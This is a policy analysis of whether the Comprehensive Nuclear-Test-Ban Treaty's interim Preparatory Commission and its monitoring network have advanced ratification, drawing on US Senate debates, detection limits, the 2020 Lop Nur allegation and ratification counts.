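# Do technical bodies set up before a treaty is in force advance binding agreements or substitute for them?

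## The test-ban treaty's interim body and the question it raises

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, everywhere. Governments finished negotiating it in 1996, and thirty years later it is still not in force. But an organization in Vienna already does much of the work the treaty calls for, including running a global network of sensors that pick up signs of nuclear tests.

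One view is that a working interim body builds trust among governments and moves them toward a binding agreement. The opposing view is that it gives governments most of what they wanted from the treaty without the obligations, so they feel less pressure to complete a binding agreement. The disagreement matters beyond nuclear testing because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would set up verification bodies before any AI treaty exists.

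### Signature, ratification and the 44 states

A state signs a treaty to formally support its text, but signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's full obligations. The state gives its final consent to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in the legislature. The treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own conditions for entry into force.

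Signing a treaty does create one duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Carlson (2019), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, records that the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat the CTBT's purpose. Not every government accepts that signatories are therefore legally barred from testing.

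The UN General Assembly adopted the CTBT on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with Bhutan, India and Libya against. When the treaty opened for signature two weeks later, 71 states signed on the first day, including all five recognized nuclear powers, according to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty enters into force only 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, so any one of them can keep it out of force by not ratifying. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), these are the states that both took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the text, and appeared on the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of states with nuclear power or research reactors.

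Most delegations did not ask for a rule this strict. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, traces the rule to Britain, Russia, China and, at first, France. These governments wanted India, Israel and Pakistan inside the treaty from the start. Those were the three states then close to having a nuclear weapon or thought to have one. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications could not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join. Russia suggested using nuclear reactors as the criterion, which would include the three without granting them special status. Australia and Indonesia would have accepted 60 ratifications by any states, and Japan 30.

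The United States wanted ratification by at least the five nuclear powers, and suggested that if the treaty was not in force after two years, the states that had ratified could hold a conference and waive the remaining requirements. Mexico objected that the five would still hold a veto, while China considered the proposal discriminatory against the five. Britain, as Carlson notes, would not support a waiver, and the final text does not include one.

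India had by then warned for several months that it would stay out unless the treaty included a timetable for nuclear disarmament. It argued that a test ban would freeze weapons development at unequal levels, to the lasting advantage of the five. In July 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, remarked that countries insisting on India's ratification "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". Johnson blames timing for much of this insistence. Negotiators had seen the equivalent clause of the chemical weapons treaty settled at the end, expected the same again, and paid little attention until it was too late to change anyone's position. Johnson's shorter account of the talks adds that some governments also used the clause to put pressure on reluctant states and regional rivals, and that India felt Pakistan and Britain in particular were using it against India.

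Weston later gave a more innocent explanation. In a 2016 legal study of the Vienna organization, two of its officials, Bauer and O'Reilly, quote the former ambassador as having assumed that all five nuclear powers would ratify and then press the others to follow. If so, the rule was a misjudgment rather than a deliberate obstacle. The rule also covered more states than its purpose required. By Carlson's count, the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids 35 of the 44 to have nuclear weapons, so their ratification adds little.

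The 44-state rule and India's refusal both came before the Vienna organization existed, so the organization did not create the main legal obstacle to the treaty's entry into force.

### The Preparatory Commission

The signatories met in New York on 19 November 1996 and set up the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (the Commission). It publishes as CTBTO, though these initials strictly belong to the permanent organization that will replace it. Under its founding text, CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), the Commission exists to prepare for the treaty's implementation and for the first session of the Conference of the States Parties, the future assembly of ratifying states.

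A state becomes a member by signing, whether or not it ratifies, so the United States and China sit in the Commission on the same terms as France, which has ratified. All signatories share the costs on an adjusted version of the UN scale, and one that falls a year behind normally loses its vote. Members aim for consensus but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The resolution sets no end date. The Commission lasts until the close of the first session of the Conference, which cannot meet before the treaty enters into force. Bauer and O'Reilly write that states expected entry into force to take only a few years.

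The resolution gives the Commission a small role in ratification, which is to follow the process and give legal and technical advice to signatories that request it. The Commission has since taken a broader view of its role. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, its description of itself, lists promoting signature and ratification among its main duties.

The secretariat opened in Vienna in March 1997. By July 2025 it had 340 staff, and its budget for that year was $139 million. According to CTBTO, budgets since 1997 total about $3.1 billion, and around 80% of that has gone to verification, the interim body's other main duty.

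The International Monitoring System (the monitoring network) is at the centre of this effort. When complete, it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, a total of 337 facilities in 89 countries. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also sample it for the gases that can leak from an underground explosion. The stations send their readings over a closed communications network to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses them and distributes about 14 terabytes of data and products a year. As of July 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified as meeting the Commission's specifications, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific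 region* (2026).

The resolution allows the Commission to operate the network and the data centre "provisionally as necessary" until they are formally commissioned, but members disagree on what those words permit. In *Navigating the CTBTO*, Mayhew and Höfter report that some signatories think the stations are only for testing and qualification until the treaty enters into force, and that the Commission should not fully maintain them yet. Others answer that neglecting the stations now would cost much more later, and that the network already produces valuable data. Some of the older equipment is close to obsolete, so the dispute is now about money as well as law.

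### What has to wait for entry into force

The most serious gap is on-site inspection, a visit by inspectors to the site of a suspicious event. States can request one only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the Commission can only prepare for inspections by drafting the manual, training inspectors, buying and testing equipment, and holding large field exercises, such as one in Jordan in 2014.

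Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. China denies testing. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of an American group that campaigns for the treaty, describes the data from the Commission's network and other civilian seismic networks as inconclusive. Distant sensors may be unable to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. An inspection might not have settled the matter either, but no government could request one because the treaty is not in force.

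The treaty's Executive Council, an elected board of member states, does not exist yet, and inspections cannot take place without it. Bauer and O'Reilly point out that the Council must also authorize the treaty's confidence-building measures and its mandatory procedure for consultation and clarification, which is meant for cases where one state doubts another's conduct.

No one in Vienna can formally find that a state has broken the treaty. The data centre supplies analysis, and governments draw their own conclusions from it. The Commission's members can meet at short notice after a suspected test, but the Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties, which would take up a case of non-compliance, cannot exist until the treaty enters into force.

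### Where the treaty stands

Tonga ratified the treaty on 7 July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Of the 44 Annex 2 states, 35 have ratified and nine are missing. Six of the nine have signed: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, but it remains a signatory and therefore a member of the Commission. The United States signed on the first day, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and no president has put it to a vote since. Republican senators objected that the treaty would hamper the modernization of the American arsenal and that adversaries would find ways to cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

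*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026, Associated Press) reported that near the end of 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. By late September 2026 the United States had not resumed testing. North Korea is the only country confirmed to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. In September 2026 the director of the Arms Control Association said progress on the nine missing ratifications had "ground to a halt".

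### Interim bodies and their neighbours

The Commission is an interim body, an organization that does some of a treaty's work before the treaty is in force. It builds what the signed treaty text specifies. It is legally separate from the organization it prepares for, and a state can pay dues to the Commission and host its stations for decades without accepting the treaty's full obligations.

Provisional application, by contrast, is an agreement among states to apply all or part of a treaty as binding before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention permits this if the treaty provides for it or if the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The CTBT has no such provision, so supporters of provisional application would need a separate agreement, for instance at a special conference. The similar phrase "provisional operation" in the 1996 resolution refers to the network's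 stations and data links, and does not put the ban on testing into legal effect for any state.

The test ban also had a free-standing technical body, one with no treaty text to work from. The Conference on Disarmament's Group of Scientific Experts worked on monitoring for years before the negotiations began, and the Commission took over a technical test that the group had started.

The effects to look for differ among these arrangements. An interim body could delay ratification of a text that states have already signed. A free-standing body has no treaty awaiting ratification, but it might postpone the start of negotiations, or shorten them by settling technical questions in advance. Under provisional application, the participating states are already bound, so a holdout (a state that has not given a needed or wanted ratification) would face legal rules already in operation, and its partners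 might feel less urgency to complete them.

### Advance, substitute or make no difference

The Commission advances the CTBT if it makes the treaty more likely to be in force by a given date after 1996 than in an otherwise identical world where the signatories never created it. If the Commission makes entry into force by that date less likely, it substitutes for the treaty. It may also make no difference, because the decisions that count depend on military rivalries and domestic politics that a monitoring organization in Vienna hardly affects.

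The Commission might encourage small countries to ratify while allowing a nuclear power to feel comfortable outside the treaty. These effects do not cancel out, because the treaty can enter into force only when all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. Tonga is not on that list, so its ratification brings entry into force no closer. Evidence for or against the hypotheses therefore comes mainly from the Annex 2 states that have not ratified.

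Thirty years without entry into force does not prove that the Commission has substituted for the treaty, because there is little reason to assume that the treaty would be in force without it. India had refused the treaty before the Commission met, and the US Senate voted it down two years after the secretariat opened. Non-ratification would be expected if the Commission were holding the treaty back, but also if it had no effect or were helping against obstacles too large for it. The 179 ratifications are just as ambiguous, since many of those states had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and might well have ratified without the Commission.

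American policy shows how hard it is to draw a conclusion from a single case. In 2018 the US government announced that it would not seek ratification but would continue to support the Commission and its data centre. Carlson reports the criticism that a state cannot indefinitely take the data while refusing the treaty that the data depends on. The policy looks like substitution, but the same government, facing the same Senate, might have declined to seek ratification even if the Commission had not existed. It would still have had some monitoring from national and civilian seismic networks.

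There is also a risk of mistaking restraint from testing for progress toward a binding ban. Nearly all states have stopped testing, and the network may have contributed by making tests harder to hide. That would be an achievement, but governments can reverse a policy of restraint, as the threats of 2025 showed. A body that helped prevent tests could still have made a binding ban less likely. Telling the hypotheses apart requires evidence about the states that were still undecided: what reasons they gave, whether those reasons changed as the network improved, and how similar states behaved toward treaties that had no such body.

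## Does a working monitoring system win over doubters?

Supporters of the Commission argue that governments will not give up nuclear testing for good unless they trust that nobody else can test in secret, and that a working network earns that trust. The argument has three premises:

1. Doubts about catching cheats keep some states from ratifying.
2. A working monitoring system removes those doubts.
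3. Once the doubts are gone, some of those states ratify or move closer to ratifying.

The Commission advances the treaty in this way only if all three are true. The United States is the best place to test them, because its senators and officials have argued over the treaty in public since the 1990s and many have stated their reasons on record.

### What the critics objected to in 1999

The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting present, leaving supporters 19 short of the 67 votes needed for ratification. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Bailey and Scheber, 2011), a study for the think tank National Institute for Public Policy, lists the critics' main arguments at the time. Critics held that nobody could verify or enforce a ban on tests of every size. They also doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without testing, thought the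 treaty would do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and would not accept a treaty of unlimited duration. McGrath, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies who supports the treaty, also describes a dispute over what it forbids.

Better monitoring could not have answered most of these objections. The worry about warheads concerned what the United States itself would be unable to do. John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told Congress that the arsenal would become less safe and reliable without tests. Bruce Tarter, who ran Livermore in 1999, was more confident in the government's programme for maintaining warheads without exploding them. Data from a seismic station in Kazakhstan could not show which of them was right. Monitoring also could not resolve objections about a treaty's duration or about what governments would do after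 they caught a violator.

The dispute over what counts as a test depends partly on detection. The treaty does not define the nuclear explosions it bans. According to Deep Cuts, a group of arms control experts, the negotiators agreed that the ban covers any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction (one that grows by itself), however little energy it releases. Critics feared that Russia and China read the ban more loosely and would gain from tiny tests while the Americans abstained. Stephen Ledogar, the chief US negotiator, testified in 1999 that both countries had clearly accepted a limit of zero. McGrath also cites a Russian official who told the Russian parliament in 2000 that a test with any fission yield would contradict the treaty. But a shared definition reassures doubters only if a breach would be detected, and tiny tests are the hardest to detect.

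Doubts about detection were a real obstacle in 1999, though one of several. Better sensors would have changed the result only if resolving those doubts had been enough to win over 19 more senators, and we cannot tell from the vote how many would have switched for that reason.

Some of the doubts may not have been sincere. Nancy Gallagher, an arms control scholar writing in *CTBT* (2006), an issue of the UN disarmament research institute's journal, attributes the Senate's 1999 vote more to domestic politics than to American attitudes toward the treaty. She also writes that when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began test-ban talks in 1958, opponents wanted to go on testing but rarely argued for this in public, and instead raised one verification problem after another. An adviser to President Eisenhower compared them to a child who asks for a drink of water and then for the bathroom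 to avoid going to bed. The talks ended in a 1963 treaty that left underground testing legal. If many senators' doubts in 1999 were similarly insincere, they would have found new objections as the monitoring network improved.

### What the network has detected

The negotiators of 1996 had in mind a system that could reliably detect a one-kiloton explosion (equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) anywhere in the world, as long as nobody tried to hide it. In a February 2026 statement, the CTBTO put the network's current detection threshold at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026).

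North Korea's nuclear tests have been the network's only live trials. The network detected all six, which took place in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. By most estimates, the explosions ranged from less than a kiloton in 2006 to more than 100 kilotons in 2017. The 2006 detection is the most impressive because the explosion was small and, a few months earlier, the Commission had completed only about two-thirds of the network, by the count its head gave in UNIDIR's journal.

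These results are good evidence that if a government explodes an ordinary nuclear device underground, the whole world will know. But North Korea announced its tests and wanted others to notice them, so its record tells us little about whether the system would detect a test that a government tried to hide.

The 500-tonne figure also needs care, because detecting an event is easier than identifying it. The network regularly records much smaller tremors, but analysts may be unable to determine what caused them. They do better near known test sites, where they can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites two experts from the Livermore laboratory's research centre who estimated in 2020 that such comparisons might reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes or less. At a new site, analysts would have no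 past recordings to use for comparison.

### Small and muffled explosions

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, and much of the shock wave reaches distant sensors. A tester can weaken the signal by setting off the device in a large underground chamber instead, a technique called decoupling. NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, compares the effect to a stealth aircraft looking smaller on radar (NNSA, 2026).

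The US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, studied such evasion in 2002 and again in 2012. According to Liang's summary of the 2012 report, the strongest muffling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent size of the explosion by a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor would be 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The Academy also warned that the method was technically difficult because it was uncertain how much a chamber would muffle an explosion. Someone who misjudged this could produce a signal large enough to reveal the test.

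Both sides in the American debate quote the 2002 report. Opponents of the treaty cite its finding that a country might hide underground explosions of one or two kilotons. McGrath accepts the finding, but replies that it leaves out how hard it is to muffle an explosion and conceal the preparations. The report also concluded that countries with long testing experience would add little to the threat they already posed, and that countries without it could not master nuclear weapons using only tests small enough to hide. But Bailey and Scheber quote its judgment that Russia could develop new battlefield weapons with yields of 10 to 100 tonnes, and could confidently test a 10-tonne weapon in a muffled explosion at its Arctic test site.

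Hidden tests could have some military value. The 2012 report found that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and that those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs.

Much of the argument is about what verification has to achieve. Treaty opponents reason that a ban on explosions of every size requires a system that can detect explosions of every size, which no remote network can do. Supporters consider a system good enough if it detects any militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator the benefit. The network has removed most of the doubt by the supporters' standard, at least about countries new to testing, but it could never do so by the opponents' standard, however many stations the Commission builds. A numerical limit on explosion size might have been easier to meet, but McGrath explains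 that it would have led to endless arguments over how large a given explosion had been.

### Did the record change any government's position?

In 2009 a commission appointed by Congress to review American nuclear strategy agreed on nearly everything except the test ban. About half its members, including the chairman, William Perry, favoured ratification, while the rest, including the vice-chairman, James Schlesinger, opposed it. Two years later Bailey and Scheber published a longer version of the opponents' case. The table compares these objections with the ones from 1999 listed by Bailey and Scheber and by McGrath.

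| Objection | 1999 critics | 2009 opponents | 2011 study | Could better sensors answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or hidden tests would escape detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| States differ on what counts as a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Warheads may become unreliable without tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The treaty would do little against the spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
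| The treaty has no end date | Yes | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Other states could block or frustrate inspections | Not listed | Yes | Yes | No |
| The treaty would not enter into force even if the United States ratified | Not listed | Yes | Yes | No |

Critics kept raising the objection about detection as the network grew. The network got better at detecting ordinary explosions, but their complaint was mostly about very small ones. They were already complaining in 1999 about a ban on tests of every size, so they had not changed their standard.

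The two later entries in the table fit Gallagher's pattern better, though senators may have raised them in 1999 too. The 2009 opponents pointed out that an inspection would need approval from 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, and that only 10 of the 51 would come from North America and Western Europe. They also noted that a country could bar inspectors from up to 50 square kilometres. McGrath answers that no single closed area could exceed four square kilometres, and sees no reason why only Western states would want to investigate a suspected test. Bailey and Scheber add that a country that cheated could delay inspectors until the traces had dispersed.

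Opponents also predicted that the treaty would never enter into force, and feared that the United States would bind itself while other countries stayed free to test. McGrath replied that the United States had already stopped testing and, as a signatory, already had a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Still, this objection becomes more persuasive with each year that the treaty is not in force, and the network's detections cannot weaken it.

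Schlesinger reportedly said that many of the commission's members "would strongly support the CTBT if there were clarification of those rules", meaning the rules on what counts as a test. The commission recommended that the five recognized nuclear powers agree on these rules. The Vienna organization has no power to settle them on those governments' behalf.

Support in the Senate rose. McGrath reports a 2009 estimate of at most 63 senators in favour, four short of the number needed. But 60 senators were Democrats by then, so elections explain the increase better than persuasion does. In 1999 the State Department had presented the monitoring network as a benefit the United States should not miss. By 2011 supporters had stopped stressing this argument because the network was nearly complete without American ratification.

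Outside the United States, few of the holdouts' stated reasons have much to do with monitoring. India based its refusal on disarmament. McGrath's 2009 survey of the others found that China appeared to be waiting for the United States and Pakistan for India, while Egypt was concerned about Israel. Israel fits the trust argument best, because its government has said the verification system must be ready before it ratifies. Its other conditions include its standing in the treaty's regional group, and it has not ratified even though the monitoring network is nearly complete.

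The dates of ratification also suggest that a working monitoring system wins over few doubters. By mid-2006, before North Korea's first test, 34 of the 44 Annex 2 states had ratified. Since then the network has detected six nuclear explosions and come close to completion, but only two more of those states, Colombia and Indonesia, have ratified. Indonesia said in 2009 that it would wait for the United States, then ratified in 2012 without waiting, but the condition it dropped was about American politics, not detection. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that Russian officials explained their country's 2023 withdrawal of ratification as a response to American non-ratification.

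There is no clear case of a holdout ratifying the treaty because the network had been shown to work. The detections may have kept some governments from turning against the treaty, or they might matter more if the political obstacles fell.

### The testing allegations of 2025 and 2026

The United States had accused Russia of very small nuclear tests for years before the latest dispute. The American compliance report for 2021 repeated the claim that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia denied a similar charge in 2020. At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. At first it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or only missile flights.

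DiNanno (2026), an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that released nuclear energy. He alleged that China had carried out one on 22 June 2020, using decoupling to hide it, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

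Robert Floyd, the head of the Commission's secretariat, answered the same day that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75, which he considered very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. Ten known Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 measured 4.9 to 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), a Californian tsunami group. Each whole step on the magnitude scale means ten times the ground motion, so even the weakest of these tests shook the ground more than 100 times as hard as the tremor.

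Makanchi is part of the Commission's network, so a government that refuses to ratify the treaty was using the Commission's data to accuse another holdout of breaking its commitments.

Floyd then added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level, and that the data alone could not establish their cause (CTBTO, 2026). The published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart. Both lie more than 100 kilometres from the former test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), whereas the American officials placed their event at Lop Nur.

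Independent researchers could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the region with strong compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, and weaker shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern, but some earthquakes do too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports a search of several geological databases that found no seismic event at the site that day.

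The American government may have other evidence. Members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it, and PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, takes this as a sign of high confidence. The institute also acknowledges that analysts may have misread a conventional explosion or a permitted experiment without a chain reaction.

The Commission's data make it fairly clear that nobody set off an unmuffled nuclear explosion of 500 tonnes or more at that time, but they do not rule out a smaller or muffled test. Even with proof of an explosion, investigators would normally have needed radioactive traces to show that it was nuclear.

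If the treaty had been in force, inspectors might have found radioactive gas or signs of an underground chamber. But they would have needed to arrive soon after the event, and Washington made its accusation public more than five years later. They would also have needed to know where to look, because the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, too small to cover both locations the network reported. The Commission is still rehearsing for inspections. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to an interview with Floyd in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

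Floyd argued that the dispute made entry into force more urgent. The American government did not draw that conclusion. IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025) reported that it had already cast the only vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty in October 2025, with 168 states in favour and three abstaining. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) gave as reasons that parts of the text conflicted with American policy or were under review, and that Washington was not pursuing ratification. It did not mention any weakness in monitoring. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the United States had last voted no in 2020, under the previous Trump administration, and no state had done so in 2024. Between the 2020 and 2025 votes, the presidency changed hands twice and the monitoring network changed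 little.

The United States has also worked on the detection problem by itself. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, surrounded by seismic, infrasound and other sensors, to improve the US ability to detect muffled nuclear tests.

One proposal would directly address the doubts about very small tests. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's permitted experiments to confirm that no chain reaction occurs, much as American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. According to the Arms Control Association, campaigners proposed similar measures at test sites in 2005, and some governments dismissed them as premature. The three governments could begin such visits before the treaty enters into force, but the Commission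 cannot require them to.

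## Does shared investment carry states toward ratification?

A government can believe that the network would detect cheating and still leave the treaty unratified for years. Supporters of the momentum argument expect such a government to gradually acquire a stake in the treaty as it pays for the Commission, hosts its stations, sends people to work there and uses its data, until ratification is the obvious next step. Each new ratification would then leave the remaining holdouts more isolated.

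A signatory pays, votes, hosts stations and receives data whether or not it ratifies, so shared investment gives its government few direct reasons to ratify. Any effect on ratification has to come mostly from changing what officials, scientists and legislators want.

### What governments put in and get back

Governments that have paid for a verification system should want full use of it, including the inspections that only entry into force allows. Argentina's ambassador came close to this argument at a 2007 conference, remarking that the scientific and civil benefits alone did not justify the system's cost, according to McGrath's *Entry into Force of the CTBT*. But Argentina had already ratified, so its impatience could not add to the number of ratifications. Spending can also weaken governments' support. McGrath reports a fear that long delay would lead members to ask why they were paying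 for a system that might never be required.

Stations should create allies in their host countries, because local institutions run most of them under contract and benefit if the treaty succeeds. The Commission's formal agreements with host states rose from 17 in 2001 to 32 in 2005 and 50 by 2023, according to the CTBTO. But some hosts still have not ratified, including Israel, which had concluded such an agreement by 2005. China certified its first five stations between December 2016 and December 2017, but *Revitalizing Diplomatic Efforts to Advance CTBT Entry Into Force*, a 2018 Arms Control Association policy paper, concludes that China had quietly decided not to ratify until the United States did.

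Politics has also delayed some stations. Don Phillips, who was in charge of installing them, estimated in 2007 that 10 to 20% of those still to be built would have to wait until the treaty started moving toward entry into force. Work had stalled for political reasons in several places, including India and Pakistan.

Training is supposed to give each country a group of experts who understand the treaty and can speak for it at home. By mid-2001 the secretariat had given technical courses to 201 people from 73 countries with stations, and the data centre had hired about half of the trainees from its six-month analyst courses. According to CTBTO records, the number of people with access to the data rose from 340 in 2001 to 703 in 2005, in 88 countries. None of the ministers quoted below credited these experts, though officials' influence rarely shows up in speeches.

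Posts and votes in Vienna are a weaker incentive, since signatories already have them. Ratifying adds a say in the decisions of the conferences on entry into force, which other signatories attend only as observers, and a chance of a seat on an Executive Council that does not exist yet. Fear of missing out on posts did lead governments to ratify the chemical weapons treaty shortly before it took effect, but no such date is expected for the CTBT. For Iran and Israel, two of the holdouts, regional rivalry has mattered more than posts. Iran objects to sharing a regional group with Israel, and McGrath found that this objection kept the group from electing anyone to chair the Commission's meetings.

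Tsunami warnings give ministers a benefit to show voters who care little about nuclear tests. In March 2005, just over two months after the Indian Ocean tsunami, the Commission decided to explore whether its data could help, then began sending readings from selected stations for trials. In CTBTO's *Final Declaration* (2011), that year's conference on entry into force asked the Commission to keep demonstrating such uses. But a state can get these benefits without ratifying. Indonesia's tsunami warning centre was already receiving the data when the country's parliament voted on the treaty.

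### The conferences on entry into force

Canadian negotiators foresaw a long wait for the 44 required ratifications, so they insisted on a clause in Article XIV of the treaty. If the treaty is not in force three years after it opened for signature, the states that have ratified it can hold a conference and decide by consensus how to speed up ratification. They can agree on any measures that international law allows, but they cannot drop a state from the list of 44.

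The first Article XIV conference met in Vienna in October 1999, the month the US Senate rejected the treaty. The conferences have continued roughly every two years. They are meant to work by making holdouts explain themselves publicly to other governments, and through the diplomacy that follows. Each conference chooses coordinating countries to lobby for ratifications. From 2003 the ratifying states also had a special representative, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, who visited the Annex 2 states that had not ratified.

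Attendance at the treaty's conferences has not grown with its membership. In 1999, 92 ratifying and signatory states attended, compared with 109 in 2001 and a little over 86 in 2023. The number of states that had ratified more than doubled between 2001 and 2023. The United States stayed away for years after 1999, but seven other holdouts attended in 2007. Of these, Colombia ratified four months later and Indonesia in 2012, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and Pakistan have not ratified.

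By 2018 the Arms Control Association, which supports the conferences, was calling them "pro forma affairs" at which governments repeat their support, urge the holdouts to act and agree on a modest outreach plan. The conferences keep ratification on ministers' agendas, which probably helps with states that have not got round to it, but they provide no benefits that could be offered to or withheld from a government that has decided against ratifying.

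### The count of ratifications

If shared investment carried states toward ratification, the required states should have kept ratifying as the investment grew. The table gives the number of ratifications on five dates. The counts come from the CTBTO's 2001 and 2005 background papers, the 2011 declaration, the Arms Control Association's *Recent Ratifications* (2019) and the announcement of Tonga's ratification. Each rate is the net change per year since the previous date. The first row's rate is measured from September 1996, when the treaty opened for signature.

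| Date | All ratifications | Annex 2 states | Other states | Annex 2 states per year | Other states per year | Other signatories yet to ratify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2001 | 76 | 31 | 45 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 75 |
| 7 September 2005 | 122 | 33 | 89 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 45 |
| 23 September 2011 | 155 | 35 | 120 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 21 |
| 13 February 2019 | 168 | 36 | 132 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 7 July 2026 | 179 | 35 | 144 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 3 |

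The overall pace fell from about 16 ratifications a year to 1.5. Among states outside Annex 2, much of the slowdown occurred because few were left to ratify. Only three signatories outside Annex 2 have yet to do so. Twelve such states ratified in the seven and a half years before February 2019, and another twelve in the seven and a half years after.

By contrast, most of the Annex 2 states that have ratified did so before there was much shared investment to influence them. Of the 36 that have ratified at some point, 31 had done so by July 2001, when the Commission had certified only 12 stations. It had certified 270 facilities by 2011 and 307 by July 2026, but the number of Annex 2 ratifications has grown by only four since 2001, after subtracting Russia's withdrawn ratification.

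The timing rules out the network's growth as the cause of most of the ratifications that count toward entry into force. Investment may still have some effect, because the states that ratified early were presumably the willing ones, and any method of persuasion would have had less success with those that remained.

### Indonesia, Zimbabwe and Tonga

Indonesia is the best case for the momentum argument because it is the most recent required state to ratify and had held out for 15 years after signing on the first day. In June 2009 its foreign minister, Hassan Wirajuda, promised in a speech reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2009) that Indonesia would "immediately follow suit" once the United States ratified. In April 2010 his successor, Marty Natalegawa, told parliament that Indonesia would go ahead without waiting for the United States, according to Budianto (2010).

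Natalegawa (2011), in *RI ratification of the CTBT to help end nuclear arms testing*, explained Indonesia's change of position. Indonesia had held back on principle to press the nuclear powers to ratify first, and that position "had served its purpose". Recent events had given some hope for disarmament, and Indonesia thought it could add to that hope. Natalegawa also cited the Commission's work, noting that more than 250 monitoring facilities were already operating, that signatories had invested over a billion dollars in them, and that Indonesia's six stations could help with tsunami warnings and volcano research. But the minister called disarmament the treaty's "core benefit".

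Najib (2011), a member of the parliamentary committee that handled the treaty, gave a similar account in *Why Indonesia has to ratify the CTBT treaty*. Najib wrote that the main cause of delay had been suspicion of the nuclear powers that had not ratified. Diplomats from Europe, America and Australia had come to parliament one after another to argue for ratification. Najib also expected that Indonesia could use the Vienna organization to press the remaining holdouts, and could use the equipment on Indonesian soil.

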